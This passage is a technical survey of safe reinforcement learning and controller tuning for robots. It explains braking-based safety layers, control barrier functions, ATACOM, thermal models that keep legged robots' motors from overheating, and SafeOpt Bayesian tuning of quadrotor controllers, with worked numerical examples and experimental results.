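In *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, Kiemel and Kröger (2022) let a robot arm make a movement only if it can brake safely afterwards. Every 0.1 seconds, a neural network outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each joint. The software calculates the range of accelerations that keep each joint within its limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). It then maps −1 to the bottom of that range and 1 to the top, so every possible output keeps the joint within these limits.

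Collisions and torques need a further check, because they depend on all the joints together. The software adds a braking motion after the proposed movement and runs both in a physics simulator. If the simulated arm comes to rest without a collision or an excessive torque, the real arm makes the proposed movement, and the software stores the braking motion. Otherwise the arm carries out the braking motion stored at the previous step. That motion has already passed the check, so an arm that starts safely at rest always has a safe way to stop.

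The joint from the earlier example has an obstacle at 1.50 radians. When the joint is at 1.05 radians and moving at 2 radians per second, the policy proposes to continue at the same speed. The joint would reach 1.25 radians after 0.1 seconds and could then stop at 1.45, so the software accepts the proposal. At 1.25 radians, the same proposal would take the joint to 1.45 and it could not stop until 1.65, so the software rejects it. The joint brakes as planned and stops at 1.45 radians. It stops 0.05 radians short of the obstacle because the software decides only ten times a second.

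Kiemel and Kröger ran 900 simulated episodes for each set-up, with one to four arms reaching for targets. No arm collided, whether its policy was random or trained. The closest approach was 0.19 centimetres, although the software was supposed to keep 1 centimetre clear. The gap shrank partly because the software checked distances only 100 times a second, and partly because it checked the planned motion, which the arms did not follow exactly. Without the 1-centimetre margin, some near misses could have been collisions.

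Training with the check in place also gave better results than adding it later. A two-armed humanoid trained and run without the check reached 18.57 targets per episode but collided in 64.8 percent of episodes. When trained without the check but run with it, the robot had no collisions but reached only 14.86 targets, because the software had to brake at 23 percent of steps. With the check on during training as well, the robot reached 16.08 targets and braked at 9.1 percent of steps. Calculating the reward from the planned motion raised the number of targets to 17.60.

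The method requires engineers to know the robot's limits and physical properties, as well as the position and shape of every obstacle. The robot learns only the policy for the task. Kiemel and Kröger trained the policy in simulation and then transferred it to a real KUKA arm. When they turned a monitor so that it blocked a target, the arm braked before reaching the monitor. The test shows that the check runs fast enough on a real arm, but it doesn't give a violation rate. The guarantee doesn't cover people or other obstacles that move unpredictably, because they can still hit an arm at rest.

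It also depends on the brakes. If the joint in the example can really slow by only 8 radians per second squared, it needs 0.25 radians to stop from full speed. If the plan allowed only 0.2 radians, the joint would reach the obstacle still moving at 0.9 radians per second.

### Limiting how fast the remaining room shrinks

A control barrier function gives a rule for slowing down gradually, without simulating a full stop at each step. It is a function h that is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge. For a joint, h can be the distance left before the limit. The controller accepts only actions that satisfy

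rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number. With α at 5 per second and 0.1 radians left, the joint may approach the limit at no more than 0.5 radians per second. The permitted speed falls with the distance, so the joint never crosses the limit if it obeys the rule exactly.

A motor cannot set speed instantly, so the rule has to apply to acceleration. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use the condition

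acceleration ≤ −λ × speed + (λ² / 4ζ²) × distance left,

where λ controls how late the joint may brake and ζ, at least 1, makes the approach more gradual. This λ is a setting that the engineer chooses, unrelated to the multiplier in the safety layer. The table shows what happens with ζ = 1 if the policy holds the example joint at 2 radians per second until the condition forces it to slow down.

| λ (per second) | Distance left when braking starts (rad) | Hardest braking required (rad/s²) |
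|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 3.7 |
| 27 | 0.30 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 14.7 |

A motor that can brake at 10 radians per second squared can follow the first two rows but not the third. With λ at 40, the condition eventually requires more braking than the motor can deliver, although braking at full strength from 0.20 radians would just have succeeded. The engineer must therefore choose λ to suit the motor's strength, and even a good choice gives up some of the range.

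At every control step, the filter built by Muraccioli and colleagues solves a small optimisation problem to find accelerations that meet all the conditions on position, speed, torque and collisions while staying as close as possible to what the policy commanded. One version stays close to the commanded torques, and the other to the accelerations those torques would cause. Engineers supply the limits and the equations of motion, and software estimates the disturbances that the equations leave out. Only the policy is learned, and it had finished training before the filter was added, so these tests concern safe operation, not safe exploration.

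On a real seven-joint Kinova arm, an unusual starting position made the unfiltered policy exceed a joint limit, and the arm's own protection shut it down. The arm stayed within the limit with either version of the filter. The filter made no measurable difference to the path in ordinary movements between two targets.

The Unitree H1, a humanoid robot with 19 joints, was a harder test. The numbers below are violations per second, measured while the real robot walked for about a minute.

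| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, close to torques | Filter, close to accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better version cut total violations by 92 percent, but almost all of that reduction was in torque violations. A torque limit applies directly to the command, so capping the command would probably have removed most of them too. Speed is a better test of the barrier conditions. One version reduced speed violations a little, and the other did worse than no filter. In simulation, both versions eliminated every violation.

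Errors in the robot's model explain much of the difference. The manufacturer's description of the H1 was wrong by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of the robot's weight, and Muraccioli and colleagues could only partly correct it. Their disturbance estimate also lags when a foot strikes the ground. They show that if unmodelled forces add at most δ to a joint's acceleration, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most δ/λ. With δ at 5 radians per second squared and λ at 10 per second, the maximum excess is 0.5 radians per second.

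Staying within joint limits also does not prevent a robot from falling. In 200 simulated trials at high commanded speed, the unfiltered policy broke a joint or collision limit in every trial, after a median of 2.59 seconds. The better filter prevented these violations, but the robot still fell, after a median of 3.10 seconds. On uneven ground, sometimes no acceleration met all the conditions. The software then either damped the joints or went back to the policy's commands with capped torques, and the original guarantee holds for neither option.

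### Moving along the constraint surface

The methods so far let the policy choose any action and then correct it. ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", changes what an action means, so that every action the learner can choose is safe. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, write each limit as k(s) ≤ 0 and add a slack variable μ, which measures the room left:

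k(s) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0.

The states and slack values that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The learner chooses only a direction and speed along this surface. Moving along it keeps the equation true, and the method makes the slack change more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the machine does not cross the limit.

For a joint whose speed the controller sets directly, the slack μ is the distance to the limit. One option in the paper makes the slack change at a rate proportional to exp(βμ) − 1, where β is a setting. With β = 4 and a surface direction of unit length, the joint moves at 99 percent of the commanded speed when it is 0.5 radians from the limit, 44 percent at 0.1 radians, and 4 percent at 0.01 radians. A random command near the limit therefore moves the joint only slowly.

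If the controller sets acceleration, the limit must also include speed. Liu and colleagues replace the position limit with one that ties speed to distance, much like a barrier function. For example, suppose the speed may be at most 5 times the distance left. A joint moving at 2 radians per second must then start slowing 0.4 radians from the limit, braking at 10 radians per second squared. They consider designing limits that account for the motors' strength an open problem in general.

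ATACOM needs the equations of motion of the parts it controls and a smooth formula for each limit. Robots often meet these requirements. According to Robohub's *robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications*, engineers often know a robot's dynamics and can write down its joint limits and collision conditions. The learner acquires the task policy, and ATACOM lets it keep learning on the real machine.

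Liu and colleagues did this with a KUKA arm playing air hockey. The arm had to hit a puck into the opposite goal while staying within its joint angle limits and keeping clear of the table. A policy trained in simulation scored on 87 percent of simulated shots but only 12 percent on the real table, where the arm and the puck moved differently. The arm then practised for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back. Performance got worse over the first 500 episodes, as the learner revised value estimates formed in simulation. By the end the arm scored on 71 percent of shots, compared with 30 percent for a conventional planning method, although the planner hit the puck harder.

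The largest violation in the evaluation shots was close to zero, but not zero. Each evaluation used 100 shots and took place every 500 episodes, so this figure describes the policies at intervals during training, not every practice shot. It is still much stronger evidence for safe exploration than a filter test on a finished policy, because the policy changed on the real arm throughout training.

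In simulated air hockey with an accurate model, 0.1 percent of training episodes still included a violation, mainly because the controller acted only 50 times a second and the arm did not follow its commands exactly. When the model overstated the arm's top speed, ATACOM issued commands that the arm could not carry out, and violations became more common. Understating the top speed generally reduced violations, but the arm hit the puck more slowly. A low estimate is therefore the safer choice when an engineer is unsure of a motor's capabilities.

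Moving obstacles make the method less reliable. In one simulated test, a robot had to reach a target among ten obstacles that moved up to one and a half times as fast as it did. It succeeded in 87 percent of runs when it was given their exact speeds, 58 percent when it estimated the speeds from noisy positions, and 24 percent when it treated the obstacles as stationary. Sometimes no available action could prevent a collision. In those cases, a barrier-function solver returns no answer, while ATACOM computes the closest compromise, which keeps the robot moving but isn't safe.

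The original method also slows movements away from a limit. The joint in the example would retreat from 0.1 radians at only 44 percent of the commanded speed, although retreating is safe. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove this restriction, so the joint can retreat at the full commanded speed. Their version first cancels any drift towards a limit, then calculates whether the action would bring the machine closer to each limit, and ignores any limit the machine would move away from.

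Magliano and colleagues compared the two versions in three simulated tasks, with 15 random seeds each. The directional version learned faster, and both versions kept violations close to zero. The directional version had somewhat more violations early in training, when the learner had more freedom to move, and its faster air hockey strokes caused small violations because the model left out the motors' torque control. The researchers also tested a variant that learns the limits from data. In a simple task with direct speed control, this variant learned fastest and most safely when they removed an initial period of unrestricted exploration. They did not test either version on hardware.

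ATACOM can also correct the actions of a policy that someone else has trained. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) places it after Octo, a general-purpose robot model. The 500 demonstrations used to adapt Octo to air hockey came from a planner without a safety layer, since they only had to teach the task.

### Working out the feasible actions in advance

If engineers have a good model of a small machine, they can calculate which actions are safe in each state before learning begins. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues, 2026) does this with model predictive control, which uses a model to plan a sequence of future inputs. A combination of state and action belongs to the feasible set if later inputs can keep the machine within its limits. During training, the software replaces any action outside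 the set with a nearby one inside it.

Suppose the example joint has a control step of 0.02 seconds and an acceleration between −10 and 10 radians per second squared. At 1.25 radians and 2 radians per second, an acceleration of 8 would leave the joint moving too fast to stop before 1.50 radians. The largest acceleration that still allows a stop is about 2.35, so the software reduces the action to that value. At 1.40 radians and the same speed, the set contains no actions, and the corrections at earlier steps are meant to keep the joint out of that state. This method lets the joint use all the range that its brakes permit, whereas a barrier condition with a low λ makes it slow down much earlier.

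Schäfer and colleagues used this method to train a control policy on a real laboratory rig with one moving joint, where the model and the limits were known. Their abstract reports successful exploration and stable learning but gives no violation count, so it is stronger evidence that the method is practical than that it achieves any particular level of safety.

The calculation grows quickly with the number of joints. A table for one joint must cover angle, speed and action, and 100 values of each make a million combinations. Seven joints have 21 such quantities, which make 10⁴² combinations. Machines with many joints therefore need an approximation. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes one common basis for it, the control-invariant set, which is a region of states where a suitable controller can always keep the machine.

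A learned fallback policy can map out such a region without a full table. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on a simulated vehicle simple enough for an exact comparison. With three seconds to reach a known safe region, the fallback covered 98.18 percent of the states that a numerical calculation found safe. Missing the other 1.82 percent only makes the vehicle more cautious, but including an unsafe state would be much worse, and the coverage figure does not measure how often that happens.

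## Learning to keep motors from overheating

Checking one action at a time does little to stop a motor from overheating, because a motor overheats after thousands of commands that each look harmless, whereas a joint can hit its stop after a few bad ones. The robot needs a way of moving that it can keep up for hours without running hot.

Most of a motor's heat comes from the current in its windings. Torque is roughly proportional to current, and heat to current squared, so doubling the torque roughly quadruples the heat. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues at Woven by Toyota found that a hip or thigh motor on the Unitree Go2 produces about 0.494 watts of heat per newton-metre squared. A motor holding 8 newton-metres therefore produces about 32 watts of heat, but splitting that torque equally between two motors reduces the heat to about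 8 watts in each.

Spreading the load matters because the Go2 shuts down when any one of its twelve leg motors reaches about 86 °C. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* describes two outdoor runs that ended this way, and in both the rear-left hip motor heated fastest. The controller can determine whether a shutdown happens. The Go2-W's flat-ground run that ended at 84 °C used the manufacturer's controller. Under a learned policy at the same speed, the hottest motor levelled off at about 60 °C.

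### Heating takes minutes, training episodes take seconds

A simple model of one motor shows why a learner has trouble with heat:

C × (rate of warming) = P − g × (T − air temperature).

P is the heat produced in watts, T is the motor's temperature, C is its heat capacity and g is its cooling rate. The motor's temperature settles at P / g degrees above the air temperature, where heating and cooling balance. With the Go2's fitted heat capacity of 421 joules per degree and an effective cooling rate of 0.5 watts per degree, an extra 10 watts raises the final temperature by 20 °C. The motor approaches that temperature slowly, with a time constant of C / g, which is 842 seconds, or about 14 minutes.

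| Time after the extra 10 watts begins | Extra warming (°C) |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.02 |
| 20 seconds | 0.5 |
| 5 minutes | 6.0 |
| 14 minutes | 12.6 |
| 1 hour | 19.7 |

In a 20-second training episode, a gait that will eventually overheat the motor heats it only half a degree more than one that won't. Longer episodes would help, but the learner would then have to work out which of many thousands of actions caused the heat.

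Rewarding a low rate of warming gives a faster but misleading signal, because it can favor a worse gait when the motor starts out hot. In a room at 25 °C, a gait that produces 25 watts of heat in this motor settles at 75 °C, and one that produces 30 watts settles at 85 °C. If the 25-watt gait starts with the motor at room temperature, the motor warms by 0.059 °C per second. If the 30-watt gait starts with the motor at 80 °C, the motor warms by only 0.006 °C per second, about a tenth of that rate, because it is already close to its final temperature.

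### Learning how the robot heats up

Ségas and colleagues avoided both problems by fitting a thermal model to the robot and then judging each gait by the temperatures it would eventually produce. The model has to come from measurements because data sheets are unreliable for this purpose. In *Estimation and Control of Motor Core Temperature with Online Learning*, Kawaharazuka, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) compared two motors on a humanoid whose motors pull cables like muscles. One motor was new, and the other had been in use for over half a year. After 90 seconds at a cable tension of 200 newtons, their housing temperatures differed by about 15 °C.

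Their motors also have the temperature sensor on the housing, but the core produces the heat. According to the data sheet for the larger type, that tension produces about 12 watts of heat in the core, which makes the core about 14 °C hotter than the housing once the heat flow is steady. A limit on the sensor reading has to allow for this difference.

Engineers had already fitted such models to whole robots. *Thermal Recovery of Multi-Limbed Robots with Electric Actuators* (Jorgensen, Holley and colleagues, 2019) did so for the Valkyrie humanoid without removing its actuators. *Temperature Distribution Prediction of the Quadruped Robot* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) added the heat that flows between neighbouring motors and from the onboard computer. Its predictions for a four-legged robot were off by at most 5 °C.

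The Go2 model is a thermal network of the same kind, with 13 nodes, one for each leg motor and one for the body. Each node stores heat, exchanges it with its neighbours and loses some to the air. The model includes heat from the windings, friction and electronics. Friction heat grows with joint speed, while the electronics produce constant heat. Air cools the motors better when the robot walks faster, but this effect is weaker on the rear legs.

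The network has 22 parameters. The strongest thermal link between motors connects each calf motor to the thigh motor beside it and carries 0.335 watts of heat per degree of temperature difference. When Ségas and colleagues removed this link and refitted the model, its typical error for the hottest motor in the test runs rose from 0.85 to 6.68 °C.

The data for fitting came from the two runs of over four hours described earlier, one without a load and one with 5 kilograms. Temperature readings alone cannot fix the parameters. In the one-motor formula, doubling the heat capacity, the cooling rate and the heat produces exactly the same temperature curve. Ségas and colleagues settled the scale by measuring the electrical power from the battery, which must satisfy

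battery power = idle power + heat in the windings + mechanical power.

While the robot rested limp on a stand, its windings produced no heat and its joints did no work, so all 43.9 watts it drew was idle power. While it stood still, its joints still did no work, so any power above 43.9 watts was heat in the windings. These segments and the walking ones gave the coefficient of 0.494. Comparing the same stance with cold and hot motors showed how the windings' resistance grows with temperature, and the result agreed with the known value for copper. With these three numbers fixed, a computer fitted the other 19 to about 190,000 temperature readings.

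Fitting the same network to temperatures alone gave an idle power of 18 watts, less than half the measured value. It also made the winding coefficient 24 percent too high and halved the friction estimate. These errors were hard to detect from the temperature predictions, which were off by only 0.98 °C for the hottest motor in the test runs. In training, they could have given a learner too much credit for reducing torque and too little for moving the joints more slowly.

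Ségas and colleagues tested the anchored model on the 21 later recordings, which total about 39 hours and include a second robot, loads of up to 10 kilograms and learned gaits that were absent from the fitting data. The mean error was below 1 °C. The team had used nine of the recordings to choose among 1,129 versions of the network, so the other twelve are a fairer test. The mean error on those twelve was 0.97 °C.

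### Rewarding a low final temperature

During training in simulation, the software keeps running averages of each joint's squared torque and speed over about one second. It puts these averages into the thermal network and calculates the temperatures the motors would settle at if the robot walked that way indefinitely. For one motor, this is the air temperature plus P / g. For the whole robot, the software solves 13 linear equations, which takes microseconds. The calculated temperatures respond to a change of gait within a single stride, so learning doesn't have to wait for the motors to warm up.

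The penalty has to concentrate on the hottest motors. The software rescales each final temperature to a number x, which is 0 at 40 °C or below and 1 at 80 °C, and combines the twelve numbers as

penalty = ( (x₁²⁰ + … + x₁₂²⁰) / 12 )^(1/20).

The high power makes the largest number dominate the result. Suppose one gait would take eleven motors to 50 °C and the twelfth to 80 °C, while another would take all twelve to 60 °C. An ordinary average gives 0.31 for the first gait and 0.50 for the second, so the gait with the dangerously hot motor gets the better (lower) score. The formula gives 0.88 and 0.50, so the even gait scores better. Unlike a plain maximum, the formula still depends somewhat on the other motors.

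The reward includes this penalty with a weight of −0.2. The calculation assumes air at 30 °C. It uses the commanded walking speed because the model predicts better cooling at higher speeds, and if it used the actual speed, the learner might reduce its penalty by walking faster than commanded. Ségas and colleagues added the penalty only after 5,000 rounds of training, when the simulated robot could already cross stairs and slopes.

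With a 5-kilogram load in simulation, the hottest motor was heading for 131 °C on average under the baseline policy, which was trained without the penalty, and 72 °C under the thermal policy. A larger penalty weight of −0.3 reduced this to 67 °C but made the robot follow speed commands less accurately on several kinds of terrain. Even with the chosen weight, speed errors on stairs grew by 18 to 19 percent, though this was only 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second at a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second.

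### Endurance on the real robot

The team then ran both policies on a real Go2, once on flat ground with a 5-kilogram load and once without a load on a factory circuit. Each lap of the circuit was 239 metres and included a steep staircase, a ramp and sharp turns.

| Course | Policy | Room (°C) | Time and distance | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 5 kg load | Baseline | 22 | 19 min, 1.1 km | Thermal shutdown |
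| Flat, 5 kg load | Thermal | 26 | 174 min, 10.0 km | Battery empty |
| Factory, no load | Baseline | 23 | 111 min, 25 laps | Thermal shutdown |
| Factory, no load | Thermal | 25 | 193 min, 47 laps | Battery empty |

The thermal policy kept the robot's legs straighter than the baseline, which walked in a crouch, so the calf motors needed less torque. On flat ground, the robot's average power fell from 244 to 142 watts, which also made the battery last longer.

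The rooms were warmer when the thermal policy ran, so the difference in room temperature cannot explain its advantage. A bigger weakness is that each policy ran only once on each course. That is enough to establish a ninefold difference in time on flat ground, but not to show how much the result varies from day to day.

The baseline was also weak. In simulation, Ségas and colleagues trained another policy with a simple penalty on squared torque. With the 5-kilogram load, its hottest motor was heading for 80 °C on average, which is hotter than under the thermal policy but below the shutdown temperature. A torque penalty might therefore have prevented the shutdown too, though with less margin. They did not run that policy on the robot, so the hardware results show that training for low heat works, but not how much of the benefit comes from the thermal network.

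The remaining margin depends on the air temperature. On flat ground in a 26 °C room, the hottest motor stayed 14 °C below shutdown. A motor's final temperature rises by at least one degree for each degree the air warms, so the same gait in a 40 °C room would eliminate that margin. The policy has no temperature input, so it would not change its gait in response.

All the trial and error took place in simulation, where overheating does no damage. The team used measurements from the real robot for both the simulated joints and the thermal model, and planned the thermal fitting runs to stay below the shutdown temperature. The results are therefore good evidence that engineers can learn the consequences of a heat limit before the learner acts on hardware, but not that a policy can safely keep learning on the robot. The simulation also understated the final temperature by 4.6 °C with the load.

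Other teams have learned motor limits from robot failures. Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, trained a humanoid to swing along monkey bars. Their simulation tracks a rough proxy for the winding temperature of each shoulder and elbow motor. The proxy rises with torque and decays over about 5 seconds, and the learner is penalized when it gets high. The team estimated the proxy's parameters from cases in which the real robot had failed, so the real motors had to be overloaded before the simulation could include the limit. The finished policy completed 14 of 15 trials on hardware.

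### Giving the policy a temperature reading

Two earlier studies from 2026 took a different approach and made motor temperatures an input to the policy. One of them uses a reward that Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, designed for a robot version of Disney's animated snowman, whose small neck motors carry a heavy head. The reward turns a barrier condition into a penalty, which applies whenever

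rate of warming > γ × (limit − temperature).

With Olaf's limit of 80 °C and γ at 0.312 per second, a motor at 70 °C may warm by up to 3.1 °C per second, and one at 79 °C by only 0.3 °C per second. At 85 °C, it must cool by at least 1.56 °C per second to avoid the penalty. The designers chose γ so that this rate matches the fastest cooling the fitted model predicts at 85 °C, when the motor produces no torque.

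Without this reward, Olaf's neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the team stopped the test to protect the motor. With the reward, the policy gradually moved the head to a more level position, which needs less torque, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C in the last minute of a one-hour run. Olaf is an easier case than a walking robot because its neck motor has a fitted time constant of only about 26 seconds, so much of the heating happens within a period that a learner can observe.

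*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reward to the legs of a Unitree A1, using the thermal network of Lin and colleagues and a limit of 60 °C. Motor temperatures hardly change in a 20-second episode, so the researchers started many episodes with the motors already close to the limit. On the real robot, carrying 3 kilograms at 1 metre per second, a policy trained without the thermal reward overheated a knee motor in about 7 minutes. The thermal policy walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery was empty, and no motor reached 60 °C. The exact ratio between the two times is unreliable because the tests took place outdoors and the motors did not start at the same temperature.

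The policy avoided heat by always walking cautiously. Qian and colleagues report that it kept conservative postures even when the motors were cool, which made it worse on steep slopes and stairs. It did not learn in training to use cool motors fully, though a policy that can sense when its motors are cool should in principle be able to.

Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, tried to keep a four-legged robot's motors from overheating with a residual policy, which adds corrections to the output of another policy. They first trained an ordinary walking policy and froze it. The residual policy then learned corrections to its joint commands, with motor temperatures as an input. The reward penalises large corrections, and it penalises warming much more heavily in hot motors, so corrections should stay small while the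 motors are cool. When the team instead trained a single policy to handle both heat and difficult terrain, the simulated robot ended up standing still, which limits heating.

Outdoors, an A1 with a 3-kilogram load followed a route of about 650 metres over grass, cobblestones, slopes and stairs. The ordinary policy overheated a knee motor after about 5 minutes. A single thermal policy, trained on nearly flat ground, fell going down stairs. The residual policy finished the route in about 13 minutes with every motor below 50 °C. This is the best evidence that a temperature-aware robot can keep its agility, but the run did not test the policy near its 60 °C limit.

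In simulation trials that began with the motors at 58 °C, the residual policy reduced the share of trials with an overheated motor from about 70 percent to below 10 percent. But the robot drifted off its path in about 70 percent of the trials on stairs and 45 percent of those on slopes, because it had learned to turn away from the climb when its motors warmed quickly. Turning away may be sensible on a wide slope but could cause a fall on a narrow staircase.

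The three quadruped studies can't be ranked by endurance time, because their robots, loads and temperature limits differed. A policy that takes temperature as an input can respond to a hot day or to motors still warm from the previous job, if it has been trained to do so. The Go2 policy instead uses its cool gait at all times, with little loss of performance on stairs.

### Why a penalty needs a limiter behind it

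All of these rewards are soft, so, as with the penalties in the simulated spaceship tasks, a policy can earn more total reward by breaking the limit. For example, suppose each degree above the limit lets a robot walk fast enough to earn 1 extra unit of reward, and the penalty is w × (degrees above the limit)². The best policy then exceeds the limit by 1 / (2w) degrees, which is 1 °C for w = 0.5 and 0.1 °C for w = 5. A larger weight reduces the excess, but no finite weight brings it to zero. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties of this kind generally match a true constraint only as the weight goes to infinity, and large weights can make a learner too cautious.

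The Go2 penalty starts at 40 °C, so it leaves a margin that this example lacks. However, it does not stop a motor at 86 °C if the robot meets a load that it never met in training. A reward for an efficient gait does not cover situations like one Go2-W run, in which the robot's wheels became entangled with another robot's and its motors kept pushing until it was free.

A controller that acts while the robot is running can respond to such events. Kawaharazuka and colleagues built one that uses the estimated core temperature to calculate how much tension each motor may apply over the next 30 seconds without heating its core beyond 80 °C. If the tension exceeds that limit, the software lets the cable out. This calculation too depends on the thermal model, so the software keeps correcting the model from new sensor readings. On a walking robot, cutting the torque could make the robot fall, so reducing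 the commanded speed may be safer. Ségas and colleagues plan to add a speed governor of this kind.

Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, combined a soft penalty with a speed limiter on a Unitree G1. In early tests, the robot's built-in thermal protection stopped the motors after about 50 metres and the robot fell. The team left temperature out of training because motor heating is hard to simulate, and penalised squared torque at the hips instead. They also fitted plates to carry heat away from the motors. The limiter monitors the hottest motor driver, the electronics that supply a motor's current. Above 120 °C it lowers the permitted speed towards 2 metres per second over 4 seconds, and at 127 °C, 3 °C below the built-in protection's threshold, it commands a stop.

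In the 100-metre race, the hottest driver passed 120 °C after 22.1 seconds, despite the torque penalty. The limiter began to slow the robot and the temperature peaked at 123 °C. The robot finished about two seconds later, too soon to tell whether the lower speed would have stopped the heating.

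## Tuning a controller while widening its known safe range

The robots in the last section learned cooler gaits in simulation. Many machines use much simpler controllers with a few adjustable numbers, called gains, which an engineer can tune on the machine itself. Each trial is a short run with one combination of gains and produces a performance score and a reading of each safety signal. Trials take time and wear the machine, so the engineer wants to find good gains within tens of trials.

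Bayesian optimisation is a standard way to tune a controller. It fits a model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next trial. The ordinary version is dangerous on hardware because the most informative trials tend to be far from anything already tried. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, note that on their drone the ordinary version would have started with gains that make the controller unstable. They used a modified form of SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues, 2015), which tries only settings that the data so far show to be safe.

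### One round of SafeOpt

The engineer lists the candidate settings and an initial safe set, often just one sluggish controller that already works. It helps to write each limit as a safety value that must stay at or above zero, such as 75 °C minus the peak motor temperature. Each round of tuning then has five steps.

1. For every candidate, the model predicts a value μ with a standard deviation σ, both for performance and for safety. The confidence bounds are μ − βσ and μ + βσ. Here β is the number of standard deviations, which the earlier formula wrote as √β.
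2. SafeOpt takes the lower safety bound at a setting already in the safe set and subtracts the Lipschitz bound times the distance to a new candidate. If the result is at least zero, the candidate joins the estimated safe set.
3. SafeOpt looks for safe settings that could enlarge the set. A setting qualifies if a safety reading equal to its upper bound would certify at least one new candidate.
4. SafeOpt looks for safe settings that could be the best. A setting qualifies if its upper performance bound is at least as high as the best lower performance bound in the safe set.
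5. Among the settings found in steps 3 and 4, the one with the widest bounds becomes the next trial.

For example, suppose a controller has one gain and a Lipschitz bound of 2 per unit of gain. SafeOpt has already certified gains of 0.8 and 1.0 as safe.

| Gain | Bounds on safety value | Bounds on performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 2.0 to 2.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 3.0 to 3.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 2.9 to 4.3 |
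| 1.4 | −0.30 to 0.90 | 2.4 to 5.0 |

Between gains of 1.0 and 1.2, the safety value can fall by at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.40. That leaves at least 0.10, so 1.2 joins the safe set. At 1.4 it could fall by 0.80, so 1.4 stays out. The best guaranteed performance is 3.0, at a gain of 1.0. A gain of 0.8 can't beat that, but 1.2 might. A trial at 1.2 could also enlarge the safe set, because a safety reading of 0.70 there would guarantee at least 0.30 at 1.4. Since the bounds at 1.2 are wider than those at 1.0, SafeOpt tries 1.2 next. If the trial narrows the safety bounds there to between 0.42 and 0.52, the safety value at 1.4 is guaranteed to be at least 0.02, and 1.4 joins the set.

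In the original algorithm, the bounds can only tighten, so a certified setting stays certified. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, if the model's assumptions hold, the probability of completing a whole run without a violation is at least 1 − δ. They also prove that the algorithm comes within a chosen tolerance of the best setting it can safely reach, which may be worse than the best setting overall.

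### Thirty flights without a failure, and then a crash

The 2015 experiment used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a quadrotor flown under an overhead motion-capture system. The researchers tuned two gains of its position controller, one for the position error and one for speed. In each trial the drone had to move one metre, and the software scored the next five seconds. The 10,000 candidate combinations of gains included some that would certainly have crashed the drone. None of the 30 trials with β = 2 scored below the safety threshold. The tuned drone reached its new position quickly and smoothly.

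Thirty clean trials in a row are only modest evidence of safety. If each trial had carried the 2.3 percent risk that corresponds to two standard deviations, such a run would still happen about half the time.

Safety in this experiment meant only that a setting should not perform much worse than the starting one. That definition failed badly when Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a different controller on the same type of drone. The controller's two settings were a time constant, which determines how aggressively the drone corrects its position, and a damping ratio. Safety was again defined by the score alone, which was the tracking error. Starting from a time constant of 0.9, the algorithm eventually classified values as low as 0.3 as safe. Such aggressive control amplifies sensor noise, and the researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash. A larger β would not have solved the problem,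 because the constraint was on the wrong quantity.

Their extended algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, therefore models each safety signal separately from performance and requires a setting to satisfy every constraint. They limited the drone's angular speed to 0.5 radians per second, since a drone that oscillates around its target rotates quickly back and forth. The manoeuvre is difficult below 0.4 radians per second, so the limit left little room for useful settings. With this constraint, the algorithm raised the damping instead of shortening the time constant much further, and it stopped expanding the known safe range before it broke a limit.

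An algorithm can also use data from gentle tests to certify settings for harder ones. The drone first flew a circle of one metre radius at 1 metre per second, with the typical tracking error limited to 0.2 metres and the same limit on angular speed. Every trial stayed within both limits. The researchers then added flight speed as an input to the model and had the algorithm use the highest speed for which it could identify safe settings. Their kernel gives results for the same settings a similarity of 0.48 between 1 and 1.25 metres per second, but only 0.03 between 1 and 1.8. The algorithm can therefore infer little about the fastest flight from the slow ones alone, and needs data from the speeds in between. The drone reached 1.8 metres per second, and any higher speed would have broken the limit on tracking error.

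### What the proof needs and engineers cannot supply

The drone experiments set β to 2, which the proof does not support. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought the proven value might be too cautious for experiments. They said that a constant β roughly limits the risk in each trial, rather than over the whole run. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, object that this discards the guarantee that people choose SafeOpt for. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation had replaced the proven β with a rule of thumb, usually 2.

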